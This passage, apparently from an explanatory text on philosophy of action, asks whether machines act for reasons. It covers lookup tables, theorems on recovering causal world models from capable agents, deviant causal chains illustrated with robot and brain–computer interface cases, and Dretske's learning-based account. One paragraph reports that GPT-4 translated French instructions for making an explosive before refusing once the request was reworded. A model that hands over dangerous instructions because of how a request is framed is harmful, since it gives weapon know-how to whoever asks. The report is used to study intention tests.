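This makes the table harder to dismiss, but it does not show that storing the results of thinking preserves the thinking. The model of the mind would have done a lot of work to produce each reply, and the optimised version does that work before the conversation starts. Whether the table is intelligent then depends partly on whether work done in advance counts. Similarly, the connection between dirt and a clean floor influenced the vacuum robot's action, but only through the designer, before the robot perceived anything.

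Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, calls the two sides of this dispute the architectural and behavioural approaches to agency. On the architectural approach, a system needs a certain kind of mechanism or organisation to act, and we study the system as a physiologist would. On the behavioural approach, we judge a system by whether it looks as if it is acting, or whether we can make sense of its behaviour only by treating it as an agent. Wong compares this with a field biologist who can watch and interact with an animal of a new species but can't open it up.

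Block takes an architectural view of intelligence. The textbook definition of rationality is behavioural, because it depends only on the mapping from histories to actions. Wong places most philosophers of action on the architectural side, since they hold that agents act for reasons and so must have the faculty of reason. This helps explain why they ask what caused an action, which is not part of the textbook definition.

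### When behaviour implies structure

The two approaches would agree in practice if the relevant behaviour could come from only one kind of mechanism. The agent-like structure problem is the question of whether this is true. Roughly, a system behaves like an agent if it steers the world towards some outcome across a wide range of circumstances. On one common proposal, it has the structure of an agent if it contains a model of the world, some representation of what it values, and a planner that uses the model to find actions that lead to valued outcomes.

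The range of circumstances has to be wide, because simple tricks can work in a narrow range. A robot that keeps its left hand on the wall will get out of every maze without loops, with no model of the maze. But a wide range doesn't exclude tables, since any behaviour over a limited period can be reproduced by a table. A table that gives the right answer in a huge number of cases is unlikely to have come about by chance, though, so perhaps something agent-like had to fill it in. On this weaker version of the conjecture, the agent-like structure may be in the program's history rather than in the program itself.

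Another response is to limit the length of the program. Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) describes a black box that takes in and puts out strings of bits. No finite number of tests can show that the box is calculating a function rather than looking up answers. But a program that calculates a function stays the same length however many tests it passes, while a table needs a new row for each. If we know how long the program is, we can rule out a table once the box has passed enough tests.

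The calculation has to allow for compression. A hundred inputs and a hundred outputs, each a billion bits long, would take up 200 billion bits in full, but the table could store a short code for each string and use a decoder to reconstruct it. The shortest set of codes gives the most common strings the fewest bits. A string that appears in s of the table's T cells needs a code of log₂(T/s) bits. If every string is different, the whole table needs at least T log₂ T bits, so the 200 cells could shrink to about 1,530 bits. A real table would be longer because this figure leaves out the decoder and the search procedure.

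In Harwood's example, the box seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string it receives. Suppose its program is 8,000 bits long, and we test it only on strings that don't already end in a thousand zeros, so that no output is also an input. After 412 correct answers, a table would need 824 cells and at least 7,982 bits, which could just fit. After 413, it would need at least 8,004 bits, so the box can't be using a table of this kind.

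The program might still not be calculating the function we have in mind, because a different program could match that function on all 413 inputs. Commenters on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* pointed out that most real programs mix calculation with lookup. For example, a program might reduce a number to its last digit and then look up the square of that digit. Harwood replies that such a program is no longer just a table, because it has captured something about the function. One commenter called calculation just a very good way of compressing a table. Harwood agrees that two programs don't differ in any way that matters much if they give the same output for every conceivable input, but adds that a finite table will eventually be given an input it doesn't cover. A program's internal structure therefore helps to predict what it will do in new conditions.

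So an agent small enough to build and competent in enough situations must contain something other than a table. That doesn't mean it must contain a planner or a model of the world.

### Recovering a causal model from an agent's choices

Several recent theorems reach a more specific conclusion. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent which adapts well enough to changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. They represent the agent's task as a causal influence diagram, and they measure regret, the amount by which a policy's expected utility falls short of the best available. Their main assumptions are these:

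- The agent makes one decision, which affects its score without changing any of the environmental variables that the score also depends on. Classifying an X-ray fits this description, but driving a car does not.
- No single policy is best for every way the environment might be.
- The agent has low regret under every local intervention, meaning a change to a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing its value or flipping it. The same holds for random mixtures of these interventions and for masks that hide some of the agent's inputs.
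- The agent knows which intervention or mixture is in force, and whoever extracts the model knows the utility function.

If an agent has zero regret, one can work out from its policies the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects its utility. This holds for almost all diagrams. The exceptions involve fine-tuned coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of the payoffs but never their average.

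The proof works by finding the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Levine (2026) illustrates this in *Math for AI Safety* with an agent that chooses between two treatments. To add numbers to this example, suppose drug A cures patients who have an infection, drug B cures patients whose illness has another cause, and the agent scores 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. Exposure to a germ causes infection with an unknown probability p. The agent can't see whether a particular patient is infected.

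An experimenter now mixes two interventions, exposing each patient to the germ with probability α and otherwise making sure that the patient has no infection. The chance of infection is therefore αp. An optimal agent prescribes B when αp is below one half and A when it is above. If the agent switches at α = 0.625, then 0.625p = 0.5, so p is 0.8. (If p were below one half, the experimenter would mix exposure with guaranteed infection instead.) Repeating this with other pairs of interventions recovers the other probabilities, and the interventions that make a difference show which variables cause which.

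An agent with some regret may switch a little early or late. If it can fall up to 0.05 short of the best cure rate, it will switch somewhere between α = 0.594 and α = 0.656, and the experimenter's estimate of p will lie between about 0.76 and 0.84. In general, Richens and Everitt show that the error in each probability is at most γ(δ), a function of the regret δ that is zero when there is no regret and grows linearly while the regret is small. The experimenter may miss some weak causal relations. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

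But the theorem applies to tables too. A designer could work out the best drug for each intervention, with α rounded to the nearest hundredth, and store the answers. The table would have low regret, so an experimenter could recover the causal model from it in the same way, even though no part of the machine would represent that exposure causes infection. Richens and Everitt claim that the policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. Levine notes that this leaves open how the agent represents the model, or whether it does at all.

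The theorem also needs many experiments. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers what we can predict about a competent agent from its observed behaviour alone. In general, the paper obtains bounds, which may rule out some actions under changed conditions without determining which action the agent will take.

### Goals with many steps

The theorem about interventions covers only single decisions, so it leaves out most of what robots do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that act repeatedly and pursue sequences of goals. The agent sees the full state of a finite environment. The environment's laws don't change, and every state can be reached from every other. A world model here is a list of transition probabilities, each giving the chance that an action taken in one state will lead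 to another.

An experimenter can extract a probability from the agent by giving it an either-or goal. Suppose a robot's suction sometimes fails to clean a square. The robot must try the suction 100 times on dirty squares, and it commits at the start either to succeeding at most k times or to succeeding more than k times. If its choice switches at around k = 80 as the experimenter raises k, the suction works about 80% of the time.

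Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimate is at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))), where n is the number of goals in a sequence and the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Even a poor agent's behavior gives accurate estimates if the sequences are long enough. With P = 0.5, n = 1,001 and δ = 0.9, the agent may have only a tenth of the best possible success rate, yet the error is at most about 0.07.

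Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the next state, no procedure can recover even a rough estimate of the transition probabilities from its optimal policy. By this measure, an agent needs a world model to plan over several steps, but not merely to react.

*General agents contain world models* also tests the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about competence. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals. The paper is explicit that its theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends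 the approach to agents that choose actions partly at random and can't observe their whole environment.

### Average performance and memory

Real agents do well on some tasks and badly on others, so a guarantee for every task is a strong requirement. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that regret is low on average over a set of test goals, and it allows agents to choose at random.

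In this argument, each goal is a bet between two options. Suppose one option succeeds with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. If an agent picks the worse option with probability w, its chance of success is 0.8w below the best possible, a proportional loss of about 0.89w. An agent with a proportional loss of only 5% therefore chooses the worse option less than 6% of the time. When the two options are almost equally good, choosing the worse one barely lowers the chance of success, so a small loss is compatible with many wrong choices. Nayebi therefore separates the clear bets from the close ones and derives a bound on the average error of the recovered transition probabilities. With 10,000 attempts per goal and an average loss of 2%, the bound can be as low as roughly 0.05.

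When the agent can't see the full state, the same reasoning applies to its memory. Suppose two delivery robots are in identical corridors. A minute ago, one passed a sign saying the lift was broken, and the other passed a sign saying it was working. Their current percepts are the same, but they should make opposite bets about whether the lift will come. An agent with the same memory state in both cases would have to bet the same way, so it would often lose in at least one of them. Low average regret on such pairs therefore requires a memory that distinguishes the two cases.

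Nayebi notes several limits to the results. A simple bet on an event shows whether the agent treats it as more or less likely than not, but finding the probability itself takes further bets at different odds. An agent doesn't have to make distinctions that the goals never test. Transition probabilities also don't determine counterfactuals. If pressing either of two buttons opens a door half the time, someone who pressed the left one and failed still can't tell whether the right one would have worked.

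A complete table trivially meets the memory requirement because it uses the whole history as its index, which distinguishes every pair of histories. Nayebi also proves that two capable agents must have equivalent memories, but only if neither makes distinctions beyond those the tests require. A table that stores every history makes many more, so this extra assumption about economy excludes it, as the limit on program length does in Harwood's argument.

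### Twenty bits about the world

How much an agent's policy reveals about its environment also depends on how many goals the agent can pursue. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate that, for an agent with one fixed goal, an optimal policy carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions.

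With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, policies that pick one action for each state. Suppose we start with no idea what the environment is like and treat all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely. Every policy is then optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best. Ties are too rare to affect the calculation. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities to about one in a million, which is 20 bits of information.

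The result holds for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same everywhere, and for several ways of adding up rewards over time. It applies only to agents that see the full state, have no memory and act optimally without randomness. Twenty bits is also little information for a world model, because an environment of this size has 360 independent transition probabilities. Each could take any value from 0 to 1, and the policy only limits which combinations are possible.

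Harwood and colleagues state that their result implies nothing about the form or implementation of a world model. For example, a table with ten rows of two bits each takes exactly 20 bits to store. The information could even be there by luck. Someone who filled in the rows by rolling a four-sided die would produce the optimal policy about once in a million attempts. An observer who knew that this policy was optimal would learn just as much about the environment from it, even though the environment had not influenced the die.

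### Looking inside the agent

All these theorems use "world model" in a weak sense. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term surprisingly ambiguous and notes that, in some uses, even a policy implicitly contains a world model. Finding out whether an agent uses a model requires intervening on its internal states as well as its percepts.

Richens and Everitt describe an experiment of this kind by Li and colleagues, who trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network formed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered it, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when that board was outside the range of its training. This is evidence that the network used the representation to make its predictions, which could not be shown from its correct moves alone.

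Richens and colleagues warn that such experiments can become circular if we use them to prove that an agent has a world model. An agent that responds appropriately when we alter its representation of the world is already adapting to interventions, which requires a causal model according to the earlier theorem. The warning matters less if someone has already found a representation and wants to know whether the network relies on it.

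A complete Othello table would have no intermediate state that represents the board, so there would be nothing comparable to alter. One could change only the record of moves, which determines the row, or the entry in that row. Someone who denies that the table acts for reasons could therefore require more than a causal link between percept and action. They could also require that the link pass through a state that represents the relevant fact, and that the rest of the program use that state to choose what to do.

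This requirement may be too strict for simple machines. The sensor-driven vacuum robot's single if-then rule is a table with two rows, so a requirement that excludes Block's machine would probably exclude the vacuum robot too.

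## A robot that sees its reason and acts by accident

Someone can have a good reason to do something, and that reason can cause them to do it by accident. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson in 1973, ten years after he argued that reasons explain actions by causing them. His *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) reprints both the argument and the example.

In his 1963 paper, Davidson held that a reason consists of an attitude in favour of some kind of action and a belief that this action is of that kind. Suppose a man exercises, wants to lose weight, and thinks exercise will help. He might still go to the gym only for the company, so Davidson argued that his wish to lose weight explains the exercise only if it helps to cause it.

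Critics objected that beliefs and desires are states, whereas causes are events. Davidson replied that the arrival of a state is an event. A driver who signals a turn by raising his arm may have wanted to get home safely all along, but he signalled when he noticed the turn coming up. In this example, the event that sets off the action is a perception.

In Davidson's 1973 example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This belief and desire so unnerve him that his grip loosens. They are a reason for letting go and they cause him to do it, but he does not do it intentionally. Davidson wrote that he despaired of "spelling out" how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the reasons for it. By 1978 he said only that they must cause it "in the right way", and he called this account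 incomplete and unsatisfactory.

The climber's case is a particularly troublesome kind of deviant causal chain called basic deviance, in which the accident comes between the agent's mind and the movement of his body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the climber doesn't perform any action at all. In consequential deviance, the accident comes after the agent has acted on purpose. In another of Davidson's examples, which he credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the enemy to death.

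### The overheated gripper

We can build a machine version of the climber. A warehouse robot is carrying a crate that it should release when its camera shows clear floor below. Its program scans the image strip by strip and stops as soon as it finds an obstacle, so it scans the whole image only if the floor is clear. After a full scan, it sends the gripper a release command.

One hot afternoon, the floor is clear and the scan keeps running. The processor heats a nearby circuit until the circuit fails. The gripper loses power and falls open half a second before the robot would have sent the command to open it, and the crate lands on the clear floor.

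Releasing the crate was the right action given the percept, and the percept caused it. The overheated robot therefore meets the causal condition if the condition requires only that a percept cause the action it supports. That requirement seems too weak, for the same reason that Turri gave no credit to a coffee machine that boiled the water by catching fire.

### A backup controller

Requiring counterfactual dependence does not exclude the accident either, because the accidental release depends on the percept. If the camera had shown a pallet on the floor, the scan would have stopped early, the circuit would have stayed cool and the gripper would have stayed shut.

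Dependence is also too strong a requirement, as the vacuum robot with the backup timer showed. Suppose a second warehouse robot has a main controller that reads the camera and a backup that reads a laser scanner. The backup sends the release command if the main controller has not done so within a tenth of a second. On a clear floor, the main controller opens the gripper as its engineers planned, yet the release does not depend on the camera, because the backup would have opened the gripper even if the lens had been taped over.

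Standard examples of dependence avoid this difficulty by leaving out backups. Woodward's *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006) begins with an example in which Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock and nobody else is waiting to throw. When there is a backup, we can apply Halpern's remedy again by holding the backup idle while we change the camera reading. The gripper then stays shut, so the working robot passes, but the overheated robot still passes too.

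Davidson discussed a similar problem about freedom, raised by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a person chooses to do something that other forces would have made him do anyway. Davidson answered that whether the person does it *intentionally* depends on his attitudes, since the other forces would not have produced an intentional act. Similarly, whether the main controller releases the crate depends on the camera. But this doesn't help us define acting for a reason, because we have to know already which releases are of the right kind.

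### Sensitivity to details

A more promising repair is to look at how the movement happens as well as whether it happens. This strategy requires that even a small change in the content of an intention would change the movement. Yashin (2025), in *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, attributes it to Christopher Peacocke.

This separates the two releases well when applied to percepts. A working robot lowers the crate over the middle of whatever patch of floor is clear, so if the patch had been ten centimetres further left, the crate would have come down ten centimetres further left. When the circuit fails, the gripper opens wherever the arm happens to be. Similarly, the climber's grip would have failed in the same way even if he had wanted to let go slowly, one finger at a time.

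But some proper movements have few details to vary. If the robot holds the crate with an electromagnet, it can only switch the magnet on or off, so the percept can affect only whether the crate drops. In this respect, the accidental release is just as sensitive to the percept as the intended one.

A movement can also be sensitive to a person's intention and still seem to be someone else's action. Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads an intention from a patient's brain and then chooses to stimulate the patient's nerves to produce exactly the intended movement. The movement matches the intention in every detail, but many people hesitate to call it the patient's own action. Some engineers might worry less about this in the robot's case, since a technician who relays commands could be replaced with a wire.

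In a related solution, Markus Schlosser argues that an intention must cause a movement in virtue of its content, and that the climber's intention does not, because it works through nervousness, which has no content. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013), Di Nucci replies that the content matters at both steps. An intention to have a drink after the climb would not have unnerved him, and a rush of affection would not have loosened his grip. Likewise, the robot's circuit overheated because the image showed clear floor and not a pallet. The reply succeeds against Schlosser's version but not against Peacocke's, since the finer details of the climber's intention still made no difference to how his hand opened.

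### Guidance while the gripper opens

Other philosophers, including John Bishop, require the intention to go on causing the movement until it is complete. Frankfurt instead argued in 1978 that a movement is an action because the agent guides it while it is happening, whatever started it. To guide a movement is to be ready to correct it if something interferes. In his example, a driver coasting downhill is happy with the car's speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. He is still guiding the car because he is ready and able to step in.

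Di Nucci uses this idea to explain why deviant chains seem wrong: the climber can't control his hand, and the gunman can't control the pigs. We can test the robot by sliding a box under the crate while the gripper is opening. A working robot closes its gripper again, but the overheated one can't because its circuit has failed. Requiring guidance therefore excludes the accidental release.

Requiring guidance also excludes some proper actions. If a spring opens the gripper in a hundredth of a second, the program has no time to correct the movement, even if it gave the command. Conversely, guidance can be present when the movement started by accident. If the heat merely trips the switch that starts the gripper opening, and the program could still stop it, the robot is like a driver whose handbrake slips and who is content to let the car roll. He may be guiding the car, but he did not set off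 because he saw a clear road.

Backups cause trouble here too, because the backup controller is ready to intervene and so seems to guide the release even when it does nothing. Di Nucci discusses a similar case, in which an invisible superhero is ready to steer a gunman's bullet but doesn't need to. He suggests that the gunman and the superhero may both have guidance, and so may both kill the victim intentionally. This may be reasonable as a judgment about blame, but an engineer can't use it to work out which controller opened the gripper.

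Alfred Mele objects that guidance still involves mental causes. He argues that the coasting driver can be satisfied with his speed only if he has some desire or intention about how the car moves, and that it is natural to say he coasts because of it. Di Nucci replies that the driver may intend only to get home and have no intention *not* to coast. He denies that actions must be caused by beliefs, desires or intentions with the right content, but not that causal mechanisms make guidance possible. The two sides therefore have less to disagree about when the agent is a robot that may have no beliefs at all, since both would have to examine the mechanism that connects the camera to the gripper.

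### Interfaces that work by luck

A brain–computer interface turns a person's brain activity into commands for a computer. Yashin uses imagined faults in such devices to test the proposed repairs. In his examples, which he models on existing systems, a user looks at an icon on a screen and selects it through a change in brain activity. The interface works well but sometimes fails to detect the user's intention.

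In the first case, the interface would have missed the user's intention to select an icon, but the user happens to blink, and the blink distorts the recording so that the interface classifies it correctly. The interface would have selected nothing without the intention, but the selection still succeeded by luck. In the second case, a later error in the computation cancels an error in the classifier. Yashin treats both as deviant chains.

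He argues that sensitivity and continuing causation are the wrong tests for these devices. The interface offers a few separate operations, so small changes in an intention make no difference, and the user cannot steer an operation once it has started. Either test would therefore imply that users never act through such an interface, even when it works. That would be hard to accept, because the interface may be a paralysed person's only means of affecting the outside world.

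Yashin also rejects theories that appeal to a mechanism's evolved function, because engineers design interfaces, though a defender could presumably appeal to the design instead. He prefers theories based on reliability, such as Joshua Shepherd's, which require the route from intention to result to produce similar results in similar circumstances. A lucky blink fails this test, and so does the overheated robot. On a cooler day the robot's circuit would have survived, and on a hotter one it might have failed before the scan reached an obstacle.

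If heat opened the gripper reliably, few people would call it an accident. An engineer might notice that the circuit always fails at the end of a complete scan, replace it with a fuse that resets itself, and remove the release command as unnecessary. Heat would still open the gripper. Many fire sprinklers work in much the same way, with a glass bulb that breaks when it gets hot.

In Yashin's third case, a perfect interface has an extra module that sometimes swaps the user's commands. On one occasion the module malfunctions when it would have swapped a command, and the correct one goes through. As in the second case, one fault has cancelled another, and the user could not tell the two cases apart. But Yashin says that this user acts normally, because the module is an outside interference and its failure just leaves the interface working as it should. He concludes that to judge reliability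 we have to decide which components belong to the system that makes the action possible, though he does not offer a full method for doing so. If the answer depends on what the designers had in mind, two identical machines could differ in whether their actions were accidental, just as two identical pre-set clocks could differ in whether their makers had known about the trip.

### Reasons without causes

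Some philosophers reject the search for the right kind of cause. Elizabeth Anscombe held that people know what they are doing, and for what purpose, without observing themselves. This is perhaps the best argument for rejecting the search, because it seems to explain the climber's case without mentioning causes. The unnerved climber has to feel the rope slip or see it fall to find out that he is letting go, while someone who lets go on purpose already knows. We also usually learn about causes by observation, so if we know our reasons without it, reasons do not seem to be causes.

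Davidson replies that we can be wrong about our reasons. Suppose you poison Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way. You may sincerely believe you acted out of mercy when the other motive moved you. The causal view explains this as a mistake about which motive caused your act. Davidson also denies that we need induction from many cases to learn of a causal connection, because a single case is often enough to persuade us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* also questions the premise, since our sense of our own limbs seems to be a kind of inner observation.

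A robot could have something a little like Anscombe's knowledge. On one model of human movement, the motor system keeps a copy of each command, predicts the movement that should follow, and compares the prediction with what happens. A robot built on this model would predict that its gripper was about to open whenever it sent the command, before any sensor reported the movement. If the gripper opened because of overheating, the robot would have made no such prediction. But the prediction distinguishes the proper release from the accidental one only because the same command both produces the prediction and opens the gripper. In the robot, at least, this knowledge depends on a causal difference between the two releases and cannot replace it.

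A. I. Melden argues that a reason explains an action by showing what the action is. If a driver is approaching a turn, knows he should signal and raises his arm, we understand that he is signalling. Davidson answers that the driver might have had this reason and raised his arm for a different one. The overheated robot is a similar case. The floor was clear, the task called for a release, and the gripper opened, so the event fits the pattern of a proper release even though it was an accident.

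### A formula for intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that applies to machines. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if, were some alternative action guaranteed to bring about the same outcome, that alternative would be just as good for the agent. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would have no reason to water them if they were guaranteed to grow anyway.

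Suppose the robot can release the crate or hold it. A crate on clear floor is worth 10 points, and the energy used to prepare a release subtracts 1, so releasing scores 9 and holding scores 0. If we guarantee that the crate ends up on the floor even if the robot chooses to hold, holding scores 10. That is at least as good as 9, so the robot intends the crate to be on the floor. The landing also makes a thud, which is worth nothing. If we guarantee only the thud, holding still scores 0, so the thud is a side effect.

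In general, let π be the agent's policy and π′ an alternative. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y if

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it],

where U is utility and no smaller set would satisfy the inequality. Ward and colleagues allow for sets because people can have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Someone might give to charity to help others, to impress friends and to reduce her taxes. The requirement that no smaller set would do keeps out side effects, such as receiving the charity's newsletter. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome.

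The expected utilities come from the agent's own model of the world. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in that model. An agent therefore cannot intentionally cause something that would happen whatever it decided.

This excludes the overheated release as described so far. The gripper falls open before the program has chosen whether to release or hold, so the robot has made no decision by which it could have intended the landing.

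A case closer to the climber's gives a different result. Suppose the program chooses to release the crate, but preparing the command overheats the circuit, and the gripper falls open before the command arrives. Releasing still scores 9, and holding with the landing guaranteed still scores 10. By the definition, the robot intentionally caused the landing, even though the gripper opened by accident.

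Whether the overheating counts as intended depends on whose model we use. In an accurate model, heat opens the gripper, so guaranteeing the heat would also raise the score for holding to 10. The overheating would then count as an intended means of putting down the crate. The robot's own model doesn't connect heat to the gripper, so guaranteeing the heat leaves that score at 0, and the overheating is unintended. Using the robot's model gives the right verdict on the heat but doesn't change the verdict on the landing.

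Ward and colleagues discuss a deviant causal chain. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. They conclude that Louis did not intentionally kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian, because he did not know they were the same person. This explanation relies on his ignorance, not his loss of control. The robot made no such mistake about identity, since it dropped the crate it had decided to release.

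Ward and colleagues distinguish their notion from intentional action, so this is less of a failure than it may seem. They want to identify what an agent is aiming at, and the robot was aiming to put the crate on the floor. Whether that aim caused the movement in the right way is a separate question.

They also give a version that needs no access to the agent's model, which tests whether the agent changes its behaviour when an outcome is fixed. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent is optimal under every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by it. When they asked the language model GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, it advised calling for emergency help and not self-treating. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user to seek help.

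The test can misidentify an agent's intentions. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, or changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

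The test also cannot detect the robot's accident, because neither the working robot nor the overheated one would choose to release the crate if another machine had already put it on the floor. To tell the two robots apart, an engineer has to intervene somewhere between the image and the gripper. Cooling the circuit would keep the overheated robot's gripper shut until the command arrived, but would make no difference to the working robot.

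## A thermostat, and whether what it senses explains what it does

When a room gets cold, a strip of two metals in the thermostat bends and closes a circuit, which turns on the heating. The cold causes the appropriate action through a mechanism that works the same way every winter, so the thermostat doesn't have the overheated robot's problem. Warming the strip with a hand stops the heating, which shows that the action depends on the reading. In a house where heating a cold room is always best, the thermostat also meets the textbook definition of a rational agent.

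Even so, few people would say that the thermostat has a reason for turning on the heating. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett accepts that we can learn something by describing a thermostat as if it had beliefs and goals, but he thinks there is also something wrong with doing so, because a single mechanism explains everything the thermostat does. If we know about the strip, we gain nothing by adding that the thermostat "thinks" the room is cold. The philosopher Fred Dretske instead thought that what is missing has to do with how the mechanism came to be there.

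### Why the strip is connected to the heating

Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, explains the distinction using the thermostat in his own house, which turns on the heater at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The triggering cause is the fall in temperature, which sets off the process. The structuring cause is whatever set the device up so that a fall in temperature turns on the heater rather than the washing machine, in this case something a person did years ago.

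The difference is easier to see when a thermostat controls something unexpected. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, imagine visiting a friend on a warm day and seeing his garage door open. The heat has bent a strip in a thermostat, which has started the door's motor. We might still ask why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps opening the door cools the house or lets the dog out, or somebody did it as a joke. The strip starts the motor in the same way in each case.

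According to Dretske, when we ask for someone's reasons, we are asking for a structuring cause. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes a passage in which he compares a thermostat to a duke who stands up when the queen comes in. Her arrival triggers a state in the duke that represents her arrival. His reasons explain why that state makes him stand up rather than having some other effect.

Dretske also requires that the state's meaning help explain its effect. It is not enough that the state has a meaning and causes the effect. A soprano's high notes can shatter a glass, but the glass would have shattered even if the words she was singing had meant nothing.

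Dretske's account of meaning starts from indication. One state indicates another if the two are reliably correlated, as the bend in a thermostat's strip is with the temperature. An electrician connects the strip to the heating because its bend indicates cold, so indication helps explain the wiring, but only through the electrician's beliefs and plans. Those are the sort of thing Dretske is trying to explain. He therefore looks for systems in which the correlation shapes the wiring without anyone having to notice it, and he finds them in systems that learn.

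*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) sets out the resulting conditions. An internal state must be correlated with some feature of the environment, the system must learn to produce a certain output in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. For example, a bird might peck at various things and find that red pellets taste good. A state of its visual system that is correlated with red pellets then comes to cause pecking. According to Dretske, the state now represents red pellets, and the bird pecks because it "thinks" there is one in front of it.

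*Minimal rationality* (Dretske, 2006) applies this approach to whether animals are rational. An animal is minimally rational if it does things for reasons, good or bad. This is almost the reverse of the textbook definition, which requires the best action and doesn't mention reasons. A bird that eats poisonous pellets because someone has dyed them red acts for a reason, though a bad one, while the thermostat does the best thing available but not for a reason.

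Nervous systems do learn in roughly this way. Lockery and Stich describe experiments on *Aplysia*, a sea slug that withdraws its gill when something touches a fleshy spout called the siphon. Different sensory neurons respond to touch on different parts of the siphon. After experimenters repeatedly paired activity in one of these neurons with a shock to the tail, the gill's response to that neuron grew stronger, but its response to an unpaired neuron did not. The connection strengthened because the neuron's activity had been correlated with the shock.

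### Why design isn't enough

Daniel Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning, when evolution or a designer could produce the same one. Butlin says the simple reply is that thermostats and plants would otherwise count as agents. The scarlet gilia, one of Dretske's examples, has flowers that change colour at the height of summer, so something inside the plant must track the season. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying because it appeals only to our reluctance to call such things agents. He suggests that autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense may give some further support, since a thermostat relies entirely on what its designer knew.

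Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that an agent must have control over what it does, and that it can get this control only by learning. His example is a simple program that plays a defender. An attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the defender has to move the same way to block it. The arrows have no meaning at first, but each successful block strengthens the connections that led to it, until the program reliably responds to each arrow with the right move. Its designers chose the learning rule but not the response to each arrow, so Räz thinks they handed over some of the control to the program. He accepts that behaviour can succeed without being learned, but argues that it must be learned to be the agent's own.

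### A network with lucky weights

The learning requirement has an odd consequence. Suppose a heating company trains a small neural network to control a boiler. The network has ten weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), and each can take 256 values. After a winter of training, the company freezes the weights. Someone else sets the weights of a second network of the same design at random, and all ten happen to match the trained ones. The odds against this are about 10²⁴ to one.

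The two networks will now respond identically to every reading, and covering the sensor or altering an internal state will have the same effect on both. Yet Dretske's account implies that only the trained network turns on the heating for a reason, because only in that network did the correlation between internal states and the cold help shape the weights.

Ludwig describes a human version of the problem. If you became convinced that someone, perhaps you, had existed for only five minutes, you would still be comfortable explaining what that person did by citing their reasons. Ludwig argues that when we ask for reasons, we therefore aren't asking about a history of learning. One could object that this assumes someone with no history can have thoughts, which Dretske denies. Ludwig answers that how easily we can imagine the case is some evidence against Dretske. He adds that we can give the person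 a longer past, as long as their dispositions didn't come from the kind of learning Dretske describes.

This intuition is fairly strong for a person, whom we already take to have thoughts, but it helps less with the networks because it is unclear whether even the trained one has reasons. Still, if a customer asks why the boiler starts at 20 degrees Celsius and not at 30, the company can explain the trained network's behavior by describing what happened during training, while for the lucky network it can only point to the random numbers. This difference doesn't affect what either network will do tomorrow. It resembles the difference between the two makers of the pre-set clock, only one of whom knew about the trip.

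Copying makes the requirement harder to apply. The company will presumably copy the trained weights into thousands of boilers. The training explains why each copy works as it does, but no copy has learned anything. If the copies don't act for reasons, neither do most of the trained networks that people use. If the copies do, a device can act for a reason without having learned anything itself, as long as the right correlation explains its wiring. A thermostat nearly meets that condition, since the electrician wired it up because the strip indicates cold. Dretske could reply that the thermostat's wiring depended on someone understanding the correlation, whereas the network's training did not.

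### Can meaning explain anything?

Dretske drew his distinction partly to address a worry about physical explanation. If nerves and muscles fully explain why my arm rises, there seems to be nothing left for my reasons to explain. Dretske answers that physiology explains the movement, while reasons explain why an internal state produces that movement and not another.

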